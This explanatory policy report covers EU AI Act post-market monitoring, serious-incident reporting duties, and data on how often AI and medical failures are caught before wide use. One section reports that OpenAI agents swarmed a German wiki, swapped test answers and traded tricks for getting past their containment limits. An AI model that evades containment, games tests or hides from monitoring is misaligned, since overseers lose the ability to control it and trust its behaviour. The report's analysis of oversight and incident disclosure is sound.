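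In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether alarms indicate harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as changes in brightness, blur and rotation, and ran them through two existing models. A test on the models' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal representations in a way that mathematically could not affect any output. The internal test still raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did.

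The size of the shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to one measure of harm, the average squared error of the predictions. The internal test did no better than assuming average harm every time. For two other measures of accuracy, however, an internal signal ranked best. Neither model met the study's own quality standard on this data and the image changes were artificial, so the ranking of signals may not hold elsewhere. An alarm that goes off when no output has changed can't be evidence of harm, so the main result doesn't depend on the ranking.

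An alarm should therefore start an investigation and not count as proof of a fault. The CV company could then have the panel score 200 recent applications of the kind that changed. Drift can also make results less stable without making them worse on average. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), accuracy for some conditions improved but varied much more.

Newer methods try to react only to harmful drift. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) measure how much different predictive models disagree on the new data. If models that agreed on the old applications disagree on the new ones, at least some of them must be wrong. In tests that included a large set of hospital records, the method raised few false alarms when the data changed harmlessly. It resembles the pre-release check for underspecification and,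 like that check, can miss faults common to all the models.

### The lack of agreed methods

In NIST's report, Rao and colleagues draw on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the infrastructure runs steadily, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. Most drift tests belong in the first category. Human interaction came up proportionally more in the workshops than in the literature, which the researchers read as a sign that it may be underexplored. For the CV system, this category would include whether recruiters still read the applications or just accept the ranking.

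Participants said that there were no trusted standards for monitoring, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that companies lacked a plan for responding to anomalies. The report is a collection of opinions and doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Still, the complaint about missing plans fits the technical evidence, since an alarm that shows only that something changed is of little use unless somebody has decided who investigates it and how.

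### What Article 72 requires

The four paragraphs of Article 72 let the provider choose which signals to monitor. The first, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page shows, requires a documented monitoring system that is proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the high-risk system. It doesn't mention the provider's size, but Article 17 makes monitoring part of quality management and lets smaller companies scale down their quality management. A ten-person company that ranks 100,000 applicants a day may therefore keep shorter procedures, but it can hardly argue that its risks are small.

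Under the second paragraph, the monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant data on the AI system's performance, so the provider can't just wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and data. Counting server failures is therefore not enough. The duty lasts throughout the AI system's lifetime. If employers keep using an old version after the provider launches a new one, the provider has to keep monitoring the old one too.

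Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, an employer might feed the ranking into an AI agent that schedules interviews, and that agent might reject a candidate over a small difference in scores. It is less clear whether chatbots that write CVs count, because they never connect to the screening system, but the provider still has to monitor them because they affect its accuracy.

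The second paragraph excludes "sensitive operational data" of deployers that are law enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exclusion is understandable, but it may leave providers knowing least about systems whose errors can lead to an arrest. The exclusion doesn't cover all police data, and a police force could usually report how often its officers found a match to be wrong without endangering any case.

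The third paragraph requires a written monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so the plan must exist before the first sale. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due on 2 September 2027. Lawmakers argued in a recital that this change would let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

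That argument is reasonable for the form of the plan but weaker for its minimum content. A CV-screening company and a maker of lifts need different signals, but a binding list could have required both to name their signals, alarm thresholds and the person who responds. Without such a list, a provider can write "we review customer feedback every quarter" and call it proportionate, and an authority has to argue about each plan separately. The template will also arrive only three months before the Annex III rules start. Arranging for employers to send data can take longer than that, so providers shouldn't wait for the template.

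To avoid duplicate work, the fourth paragraph lets makers of products that already need a monitoring plan under their own law, such as medical devices, add the AI elements to that plan if it gives equivalent protection. Banks and insurers have the same option for the uses in point 5 of Annex III, which include credit scoring.

### Logs, employers' duties and corrective action

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help with post-market monitoring. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. For each application, the CV company should log at least the version, language, layout, score and rank, and whether the recruiter opened it.

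Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Employers have a similar duty for the logs they control. Six months is too short to connect scores with performance reviews, which usually come after a year. Data protection law, however, encourages early deletion. The company could delete the CVs after a few months and keep the scores under a code that only the employer can link to a person.

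Under Article 26(5), employers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the only instruction on monitoring is to "monitor the system regularly", an employer can comply by doing very little. If an employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Employers have further reporting duties after a serious incident.

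Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system no longer complies with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell its customers. If the system also presents a risk of the kind described above, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authority. A drift alarm alone probably isn't reason enough to consider the system non-compliant. But if the panel then confirms that the system puts 5% of strong Portuguese applicants in the bottom half, against a limit of 1%, the company would struggle to deny that it has sufficient reason.

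This gives providers an incentive to monitor less carefully, because they will then find fewer reasons to act. The main safeguard is the word "actively" in Article 72, but it will work only if authorities read monitoring plans before something goes wrong.

Article 9(2)(c) also requires the company to evaluate other risks that may arise, based on data from post-market monitoring. If monitoring shows that recruiters hardly ever read below the top ten, a test programme built around the top 30 is out of date, and the company has to revise its risk assessment and probably its pass marks.

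### Monitoring general-purpose models

Article 72 covers only high-risk systems. The Code of Practice gives the details for general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's page, signatories continuously assess risks under Measure 1.2, partly through post-market monitoring. Depending on the results, they assess the risks in more depth or repeat the full assessment.

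Under Measure 3.5, signatories gather information on the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to judge whether its risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, watching public forums and code repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. If a signatory runs its own products on the model, it has to monitor the model there too. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies.

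The Code's monitoring provisions are more specific than Article 72, particularly on outside access. They also suit models with public weights, because the developers of these models have no logs of how other people use them and depend on forums, repositories and researchers for that information. But like the Code's pre-release evaluations, the provisions cover only large-scale dangers.

### A monitoring plan for the CV-screening system

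The core of the company's plan could look like this. The thresholds are invented, except where the calculations above produced them.

| Signal | Source and frequency | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable files | Own logs, hourly | Twice the usual rate for that hour | Engineer on duty returns to the previous version |
| Layouts and languages | Own logs, daily | PSI above 0.004, or CUSUM above 9.8 in any of the 120 combinations | Analyst has the panel score 200 affected applications within a week |
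| Scores | Own logs, daily for each language | Average moves by more than 3 points | Same check by the panel |
| Missed strong applicants | Two random applications from the bottom half of each vacancy, daily | 18 confirmed finds | Head of testing investigates within two working days |
| Applicant groups | Counts from employers, quarterly | Shortlisting rate of one group below 0.9 of another's | Head of testing compares applicants with similar qualifications |
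| Complaints and overruled rankings | Employers and applicants, weekly | Three of the same kind in a month | Support staff pass them to the head of testing |
| Performance of people hired | Employers, yearly | Reviews no better for high scorers | Company reconsiders what the score measures |

The plan also has to name one person who can switch the system off without asking the sales department. It should state how long the company keeps each record, how it will monitor other AI systems connected to the product, and when it last tested the alarms. The company can test them by adding a few hundred artificial two-column CVs to a copy of the day's data and checking whether anyone responds. The company reviews the plan together with the risk assessment once a year and after each confirmed fault.

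The test for applicant groups is weaker than the pass mark the company used before release because the quarterly counts cover all applicants, not only those the panel had found suitable. A ratio of 0.85 may reflect real differences in qualifications, so the company responds by making a comparison rather than withdrawing the system immediately.

### Whether providers can see enough

The most serious objection to Article 72 is that it gives the duty to the provider while much of the data belongs to deployers. The Act doesn't require employers, for example, to hand over hiring decisions or performance reviews. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". NIST's workshops and literature review point to the same gap. Rao and colleagues cite one source that found developers don't know how customers use their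 models unless the customers tell them. Another source they cite lists personal data in logs and privacy promises to business customers as legal obstacles to sharing.

How serious this is depends on how the company supplies the product. If the company runs the system on its own servers, it receives every application and produces every score, so it can calculate four of the seven signals with little or no help. It still needs a contract and a legal basis under data protection law to use customers' data for monitoring. If the software runs on the employer's systems instead, the company may see none of this data. In both cases, it relies on employers for random reading, decisions and outcomes.

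The company could deal with much of this by contract, making the quarterly counts and the two extra applications per vacancy a condition of sale. Article 25 requires a written agreement only with the provider's suppliers, not with its customers. A small company will find it hard to impose such terms on a large employer, especially if a competitor doesn't ask for them. Some employers will also dislike collecting evidence that they have discriminated.

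The technical solution is to run the calculation at the employer instead of sending the data elsewhere. A program there counts how many applicants from each group reached the shortlist and sends only the totals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) uses simulation to test whether such a federated service is feasible for medical AI. The approach fits the rules on sensitive data well. The exception in Article 4a for checking bias also covers employers, but it forbids them to give other parties access to the data. Totals for large enough groups aren't personal data, so the employer can share them.

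Totals can still expose individuals when a group is small. If a vacancy has two disabled applicants and neither reaches the shortlist, anyone who sees the count knows what happened to both. The program therefore has to withhold the counts for small groups or combine vacancies over several months, so the company gets the least information about the groups it already knows least about. Nor can the company find the cause of a fault from totals. To find out why the system ranks Portuguese nurses too low, for example, somebody has to read their CVs.

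The objection therefore doesn't excuse a provider that runs its own service, but it is fair for software installed on the customer's systems. It is strongest for outcomes, which a provider can't obtain by any technical method if the employer doesn't record them. The Commission could help by adding a standard data clause to its 2027 template, listing what deployers should send back and how often. The clause would be voluntary, like the rest of the template, but a small provider could show it to a large employer as normal industry terms.

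## Serious incidents and the duty to report them

Some faults hurt people before monitoring reveals them. If the harm is severe enough, the event is a "serious incident" and the provider must report it to a public authority, usually within days. Article 73 of the AI Act imposes this duty on providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55 imposes it on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. So far the duty matters mainly for providers of these models, because on the better reading of the dates Article 73 covers no Annex III system before December 2027.

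### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious damage to somebody's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on ethnic discrimination in hiring;
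- serious damage to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation. The CV system's 100 or so wrong scores a day are all malfunctions, but the company has to report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. For example, the company might find during shadow running that a new version gives lower scores to people with Turkish names, and never release it. A complaint is somebody's report that something went wrong. It may help the company discover a serious incident, but it can also be mistaken.

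A serious incident can also happen without a malfunction, for example if a system designed to mark down career gaps discriminates against women. The draft guidance is inconsistent about such cases. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which would leave them out, but it also lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as a reportable infringement, with no mention of intent. The example fits the purpose of the rule better than the description does.

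The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published it by early December, so providers have only the draft to go by. The final version won't bind courts either.

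The draft is most helpful on health, where it counts an injury as serious if, for example, it threatens life, permanently or temporarily impairs a bodily function, or puts somebody in hospital. For infrastructure, a disruption must be "irreversible", which excludes a great deal. The draft's examples include destroyed equipment that the operator can't readily replace and lost patient records that nobody can reconstruct. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, technicians had nearly all the affected computers running again within two weeks. If an AI system caused a similar outage, the disruption alone probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, although a patient's death in an affected hospital would.

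The Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious for it to count as a serious incident. The Commission proposes to add that condition, so that providers report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". It has a good reason, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and on a literal reading an AI assistant that sends one email to the wrong address could cause a serious incident. But requiring a large scale goes too far in cases of discrimination. If the CV system excludes every Roma applicant at one small employer, it may affect only 20 people, but the authority should still hear about it.

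### Direct and indirect causes

The draft guidance uses a test familiar from liability cases. The AI system caused the harm if, without the incident or malfunction, the harm would not have happened in that form, or probably wouldn't have. The system can also cause harm indirectly, as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment after relying on software that misread a scan, or when a bank refuses a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged the customer as unreliable.

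One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the invented CV system. In it, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only applications that pass this first check. If a recruiter read every application without looking at the scores, a low score might have no effect. But recruiters using the CV system mostly read the top 30, so for most applicants a low rank is effectively a rejection.

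Under the draft, a system can be an indirect cause only if people use it for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. For example, a recruiter who rejects everybody below a certain score is misusing the system foreseeably, so the provider can't blame the recruiter for the result. If the recruiter accidentally deletes the shortlist, however, the error has little to do with the system.

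### The deadlines for high-risk systems

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. Under the consolidated text from the AI Act Service Desk, it must do so immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. It has 15 days at most, counted from when it learns of the incident itself or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does.

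If someone dies, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at the latest. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement". That term covers, among other things, the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once, if it harms people's collective interests.

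Neither the Act nor the draft guidance defines when a company becomes aware of an incident. Awareness can't be meant to begin only when the company's investigation ends, because a slow investigation would then postpone the reporting deadline. It is also unclear when the deadline runs from the deployer's knowledge. The phrase "where applicable" probably refers to cases in which a deployer can't reach the provider and has to report in its place. Under the draft, deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours and treat it as unreachable if it doesn't answer within another 24.

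A provider can meet a deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later. It then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation changes the system in a way that could hide the causes. The draft extends this rule to any change that could hamper the later assessment, including software updates and edits to log files. A company that updates its product every week could easily break this rule by accident. After an incident, it should stop routine updates and automatic deletion of logs, and keep a working copy of the version involved. The provider doesn't need the authority's permission to fix the system.

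The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. A week is rarely enough to establish the cause, so these will often be temporary measures, such as a ban on further sales. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. National authorities notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

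### Two examples

Suppose the CV company has sold its system in Germany, the Netherlands and Austria, and it turns out in March 2028 that the system is rejecting applicants of Turkish origin.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | Employers' quarterly counts show that applicants of Turkish origin reach the shortlist 0.6 times as often as others, well below the alarm threshold of 0.9 |
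| Wednesday 8 March | The head of testing replaces German names with Turkish ones on 500 CVs, and the average score falls by 12 points. The company saves the faulty version and its logs, switches off the ranking and sends an incomplete report to all three authorities |
| Friday 10 March | The two-day limit ends, if the company became aware on 8 March |
| Wednesday 15 March | The authorities' seven days end |
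| Thursday 23 March | The 15-day limit would have ended, had the case affected only one country |

The two-day limit probably applies because the same discrimination happened in three member states at once. The Commission's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, but a whole group also shares an interest in equal treatment in hiring. A company that had planned for a 15-day limit and used all of it would report 13 days late.

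The counts of 6 March could still have reflected differences in qualifications, so the company has a good argument that it wasn't yet aware of an incident. An authority might disagree, in which case the deadline was 8 March. The company avoids the dispute by sending an incomplete report that day.

The reporting deadline does little to limit the harm. If 3% of applicants are of Turkish origin, each further day of ranking affects 3,000 more people. Article 20 requires the company to stop this immediately, whatever the reporting deadline. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the rejected applicants, although the authorities' notice to the equality bodies makes it more likely that someone will.

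A fatal incident could involve, for example, software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. In this example, the software isn't a medical device, and its provider has no similar reporting duties under other laws.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 June | The software gives a call about chest pain a low priority. The dispatcher accepts this, the ambulance takes 50 minutes and the patient dies |
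| Monday 12 June | The ambulance service reviews the call, suspects the software, stops using it and informs the provider and the authority |
| Tuesday 13 June | The provider reproduces the low ranking from the saved call and sends an incomplete report |
| Tuesday 20 June | The authority's seven days end |
| Thursday 22 June | The 10-day limit ends, if it runs from the ambulance service's discovery |
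| September | Doctors give their opinion on the death, and the provider completes its report |

The software is still part of the chain of causes even though the dispatcher made the decision. If the doctors conclude in September that the patient would have died even with an ambulance there in eight minutes, the death was probably not a serious incident. The provider was still right to report it in June, because a suspected link was enough.

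### Narrower duties for some providers

If the emergency software were a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for a breach of fundamental rights. The manufacturer would report the death under the EU's medical device law, which has the same deadlines of 15, 10 and two days. This avoids two reports on one death, but a regulator who looks only at AI Act reports will miss many of the worst medical incidents.

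The same reduction applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission's draft guidance applies it to AI systems for critical infrastructure in general, because EU laws on cybersecurity and on critical services already require reports in those sectors. The Act's wording is narrower, because it depends on whether the provider itself has such a duty. A small software company that sells to a water utility may have none, even though the utility does. On the Commission's reading, that company wouldn't have to report a ruined pumping station under the AI Act. The final guidance should correct this.

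### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not set a deadline in days. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice follow the deadlines in Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

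| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

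Under the Code, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a company reads about a cyberattack in May and discovers in July that the attackers used its model, it has five days from the discovery to report it. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report them.

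The cybersecurity row goes beyond Article 3(49), which doesn't mention cyberattacks. A break-in that steals data but damages nothing might fall outside the Act's list unless it breaches data protection rules. Companies that have signed the Code still have to report it if it is serious. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, and the Commission's draft refers model providers to the Code and to separate guidelines.

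Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, but that three measures in the Code require signatories to consider them, for instance when deciding whether to update a risk assessment. The Code also calls for data on related near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident, so providers never have to report a near miss alone to the AI Office.

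### The agents on the German wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had spent part of the spring on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Thousands of agents then left between 15,000 and 18,000 messages, depending on the count. They exchanged answers to test questions and tricks for getting past the limits meant to contain them, according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle.

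OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the company had known about the episode for some time and hadn't disclosed it.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the episode to the EU. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered questions about the wiki by saying, "We have indeed received an incident report". AFP, Reuters and the Belgian agency Belga took this to mean a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. The agencies' version has more support, but Regnier didn't name the incident in the quoted remark, so he could have meant the report on Hugging Face.

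If OpenAI did report the wiki, the public doesn't know whether it did so on time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Regnier wouldn't give the date. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before the company spoke publicly. If the 15-day limit applied and OpenAI waited until the researchers had published, it was probably late.

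Hennis doubts that any limit applied. Nobody died, infrastructure kept working, and messages on a dormant wiki hardly amount to serious damage to property. The Code's category of cyberattacks doesn't fit well either, because the site let anybody write on it. This reading seems right on the published facts, although the agents' tricks for escaping containment may have led to more serious events that nobody has described. (Whether Article 55 applied at all also depends on whether the agents ran on a model already on the market.)

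Hennis suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report anyway. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI would have looked bad arguing about definitions when it had just promised more openness. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, together with six reports from the previous six months.

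### The AI Office's questions

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage with model providers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

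Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said in October that the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. As Uuk notes, it asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' response, and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission shouldn't have needed to ask how many incidents there were if it had received a report on every relevant one. Either the companies had left out incidents they should have reported, or the definition excluded incidents the Commission wanted to know about. The wiki case suggests the definition is at least part of the problem.

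### Powers and fines

The Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model and require the provider to reduce its risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled "in extreme cases", as Regnier said on 11 September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had announced no such step against OpenAI or Anthropic.

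Fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete information in response to a request.

For high-risk systems, national authorities can demand documents and test data and, under strict conditions, source code. They can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Act's main fines for providers have the same limits as those for models, except that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts. If the CV company has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000.

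The 2024 text of Article 99 lists the duties whose breach can lead to these fines. The list omits Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, but includes Article 17, which requires them to have written procedures for doing so. A provider with no procedure could therefore face these fines, while the penalty for one that has a procedure and ignores it may depend on national law. National lawmakers should make sure that a provider is never better off concealing an incident than reporting it.

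### Whether the threshold is too high

Companies complain mainly that the threshold is vague. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are undefined or only loosely described, which makes it hard to write an internal procedure. The draft guidance clarifies some points but confuses others. It lists "disruption in social and economic activities" as an example of a serious disruption of infrastructure, which could cover something as minor as a delayed train. For damaged property, it calls the cost of repair "not decisive" but also sets a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. Sending a short report in doubtful cases solves some of these problems, but a company still has to decide which cases are doubtful.

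The argument for a high threshold is that authorities must be able to read the reports they receive. The Commission's draft calls this a "filtering function". BSA (2025), an association of software companies, also wants reports to focus on serious harms. The CV company's example supports this argument for high-risk systems. If the company had to report every wrong score, it alone would send more than 36,000 reports a year, and an authority could easily overlook the one about ethnic discrimination.

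This argument is much weaker for the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each reported ten near misses a month, the AI Office would receive 1,800 short reports a year, which a small team could read. The number of companies may grow as more models pass the computing threshold, but the Commission can raise that threshold.

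There is currently no deadline for reporting that a model has escaped its limits if it did no measurable damage. Constantin (2026) made this point about the wiki incident in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Such an incident can be the best warning before a harmful one. OpenAI's agents were on the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face, and an early report would have given the AI Office a reason to ask how the company contained them. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

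Other EU laws already require reports of events that could have caused harm. Under the NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, companies in important sectors must report incidents capable of causing severe disruption, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. Aviation law has a similar rule for events that could have endangered an aircraft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

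The simplest improvement would use the near-miss tracking that the Code already requires. Signatories could send the AI Office a quarterly list with a few lines on each case, and report immediately if a model escaped a test environment. The AI Office would see whether near misses were becoming more frequent, and companies wouldn't have to prepare a full report on each one.

A longer list of reportable events still wouldn't help if companies kept quiet about them. Outsiders made both the wiki episode and the RubyGems case public. OpenAI had noticed the wiki episode, so better detection wouldn't have been enough there, though The Next Web is right that the reporting system also fails when the provider doesn't notice an incident. According to Uuk, a group of civil society organisations and researchers called on EU leaders in November to build up the capacity to verify what providers declare.

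The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on others' models, so providers are not its only source of information. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could be another source. They are well placed to notice an incident that a company hasn't reported. The Act doesn't require them to tell the AI Office, but each company could allow them to do so in its contract with them.

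## How often failures have been caught before wide use

Nobody seems to have measured the catch rate for AI systems, meaning the share of a system's serious failures found before most users are exposed to them. Incident reports cover only the failures that got past testing, staged rollout and monitoring. Judging how well these practices work also requires knowing how many failures they stopped. Researchers have counted recalls and publicly known incidents, and a few companies have explained in detail how particular failures got through.

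### Why the catch rate is hard to measure

Let E be the number of serious failures found early, L the number found after most users were exposed, and U the number that nobody ever finds. Then:

catch rate = E / (E + L + U)

Suppose the CV-screening system has 20 serious faults over several years. The company finds 12 in testing, two in staged rollout and three later, and nobody ever notices the other three. The true catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The company doesn't know about the three unnoticed faults, so it calculates 14 out of 17, or 82%. Companies seldom publish faults they fixed before release. If the public hears about only one of the 14 early catches and all three later ones, the rate based on public reports is one out of four, or 25%. So a company's figure will tend to be too high and a figure based on news reports too low, even if everybody is honest.

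The catch rate also depends on what counts as exposure. Here, users count as exposed once they have used the faulty version, even if it worked for them. Counting only the people the failure affected makes the rate look much better. The definition of "serious" also matters because tests easily find trivial faults, and a company that counts them all can report a very high rate.

There are two ways to estimate how many faults testers have missed. The first is a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. If one team of testers finds 12 faults, and a second team working independently finds 10, including eight of those 12, then the second team found two-thirds of the first team's faults. If it also found two-thirds of all faults, there are 15 in total, and the teams together have found 14, leaving one undiscovered. Both teams are likely to find the same easy faults, which would make the estimate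 too low.

The second way is to plant faults. If the company hides 20 in a copy of its system and its testers find 14, the catch rate for planted faults is again 70%, although with so few faults the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, ran an experiment of this kind on a system that retrieves documents, writes answers and uses tools. They injected 23 kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each. Automatic checks on the quality of what passed between the components caught 73% of the failures in which the system kept running but gave worse answers. The researchers chose the faults and also calibrated the checks, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share of faults that nobody had anticipated.

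### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The best aggregate data are on medical devices, because US manufacturers have to report many recalls to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them. For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Nearly all had come through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require a manufacturer to test a device prospectively on people.

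The researchers found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of the devices studied. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. A recall often means a correction, such as a software update, and the device can stay in use. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. A few devices had many recalls each, but first recalls also tended to come early. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within one year of clearance and 8.2% within five.

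An early recall means that testing missed a fault which a few months of use revealed, and that somebody noticed it fairly quickly. A high share of early recalls therefore suggests that testing was weak but monitoring worked moderately well. Some of the 890 devices without a recall have no serious faults, but others may have faults that nobody has looked for. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, was in use at hundreds of hospitals when outside researchers showed how many patients it missed. The recall data also exclude software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls, and such an update would be the easiest way for a company to repair an AI model.

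Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This is consistent with testing catching failures, but careful companies may both test more and build better devices. The researchers suggest requiring prospective evaluation, in which a manufacturer tries the device on new patients. Their data provide little evidence that this works better than testing on past data. Among recalled devices, those tested prospectively averaged 2.0 recalls and those tested on past data 1.9, compared with 3.4 for devices with no reported validation.

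Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too fast. A simpler explanation is that they sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. This objection is weak because the researchers took the recalls from a database run by the FDA, which is part of the department.

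### Safety problems in approved drugs

New drugs usually go through far more testing on people than AI devices do, but many serious problems still appear later. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, which found that about one-third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 needed a significant safety action afterwards, most commonly a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. The review also cites an older study in which only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

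The share is higher for drugs approved on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took a safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and the FDA withdrew only two drugs for safety reasons. Cancer drugs are often toxic and doctors watch the patients closely, so early approval probably explains only part of the difference.

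Trials miss so much partly because they are small. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients had could still affect 1,000 of the first million people who take the drug.

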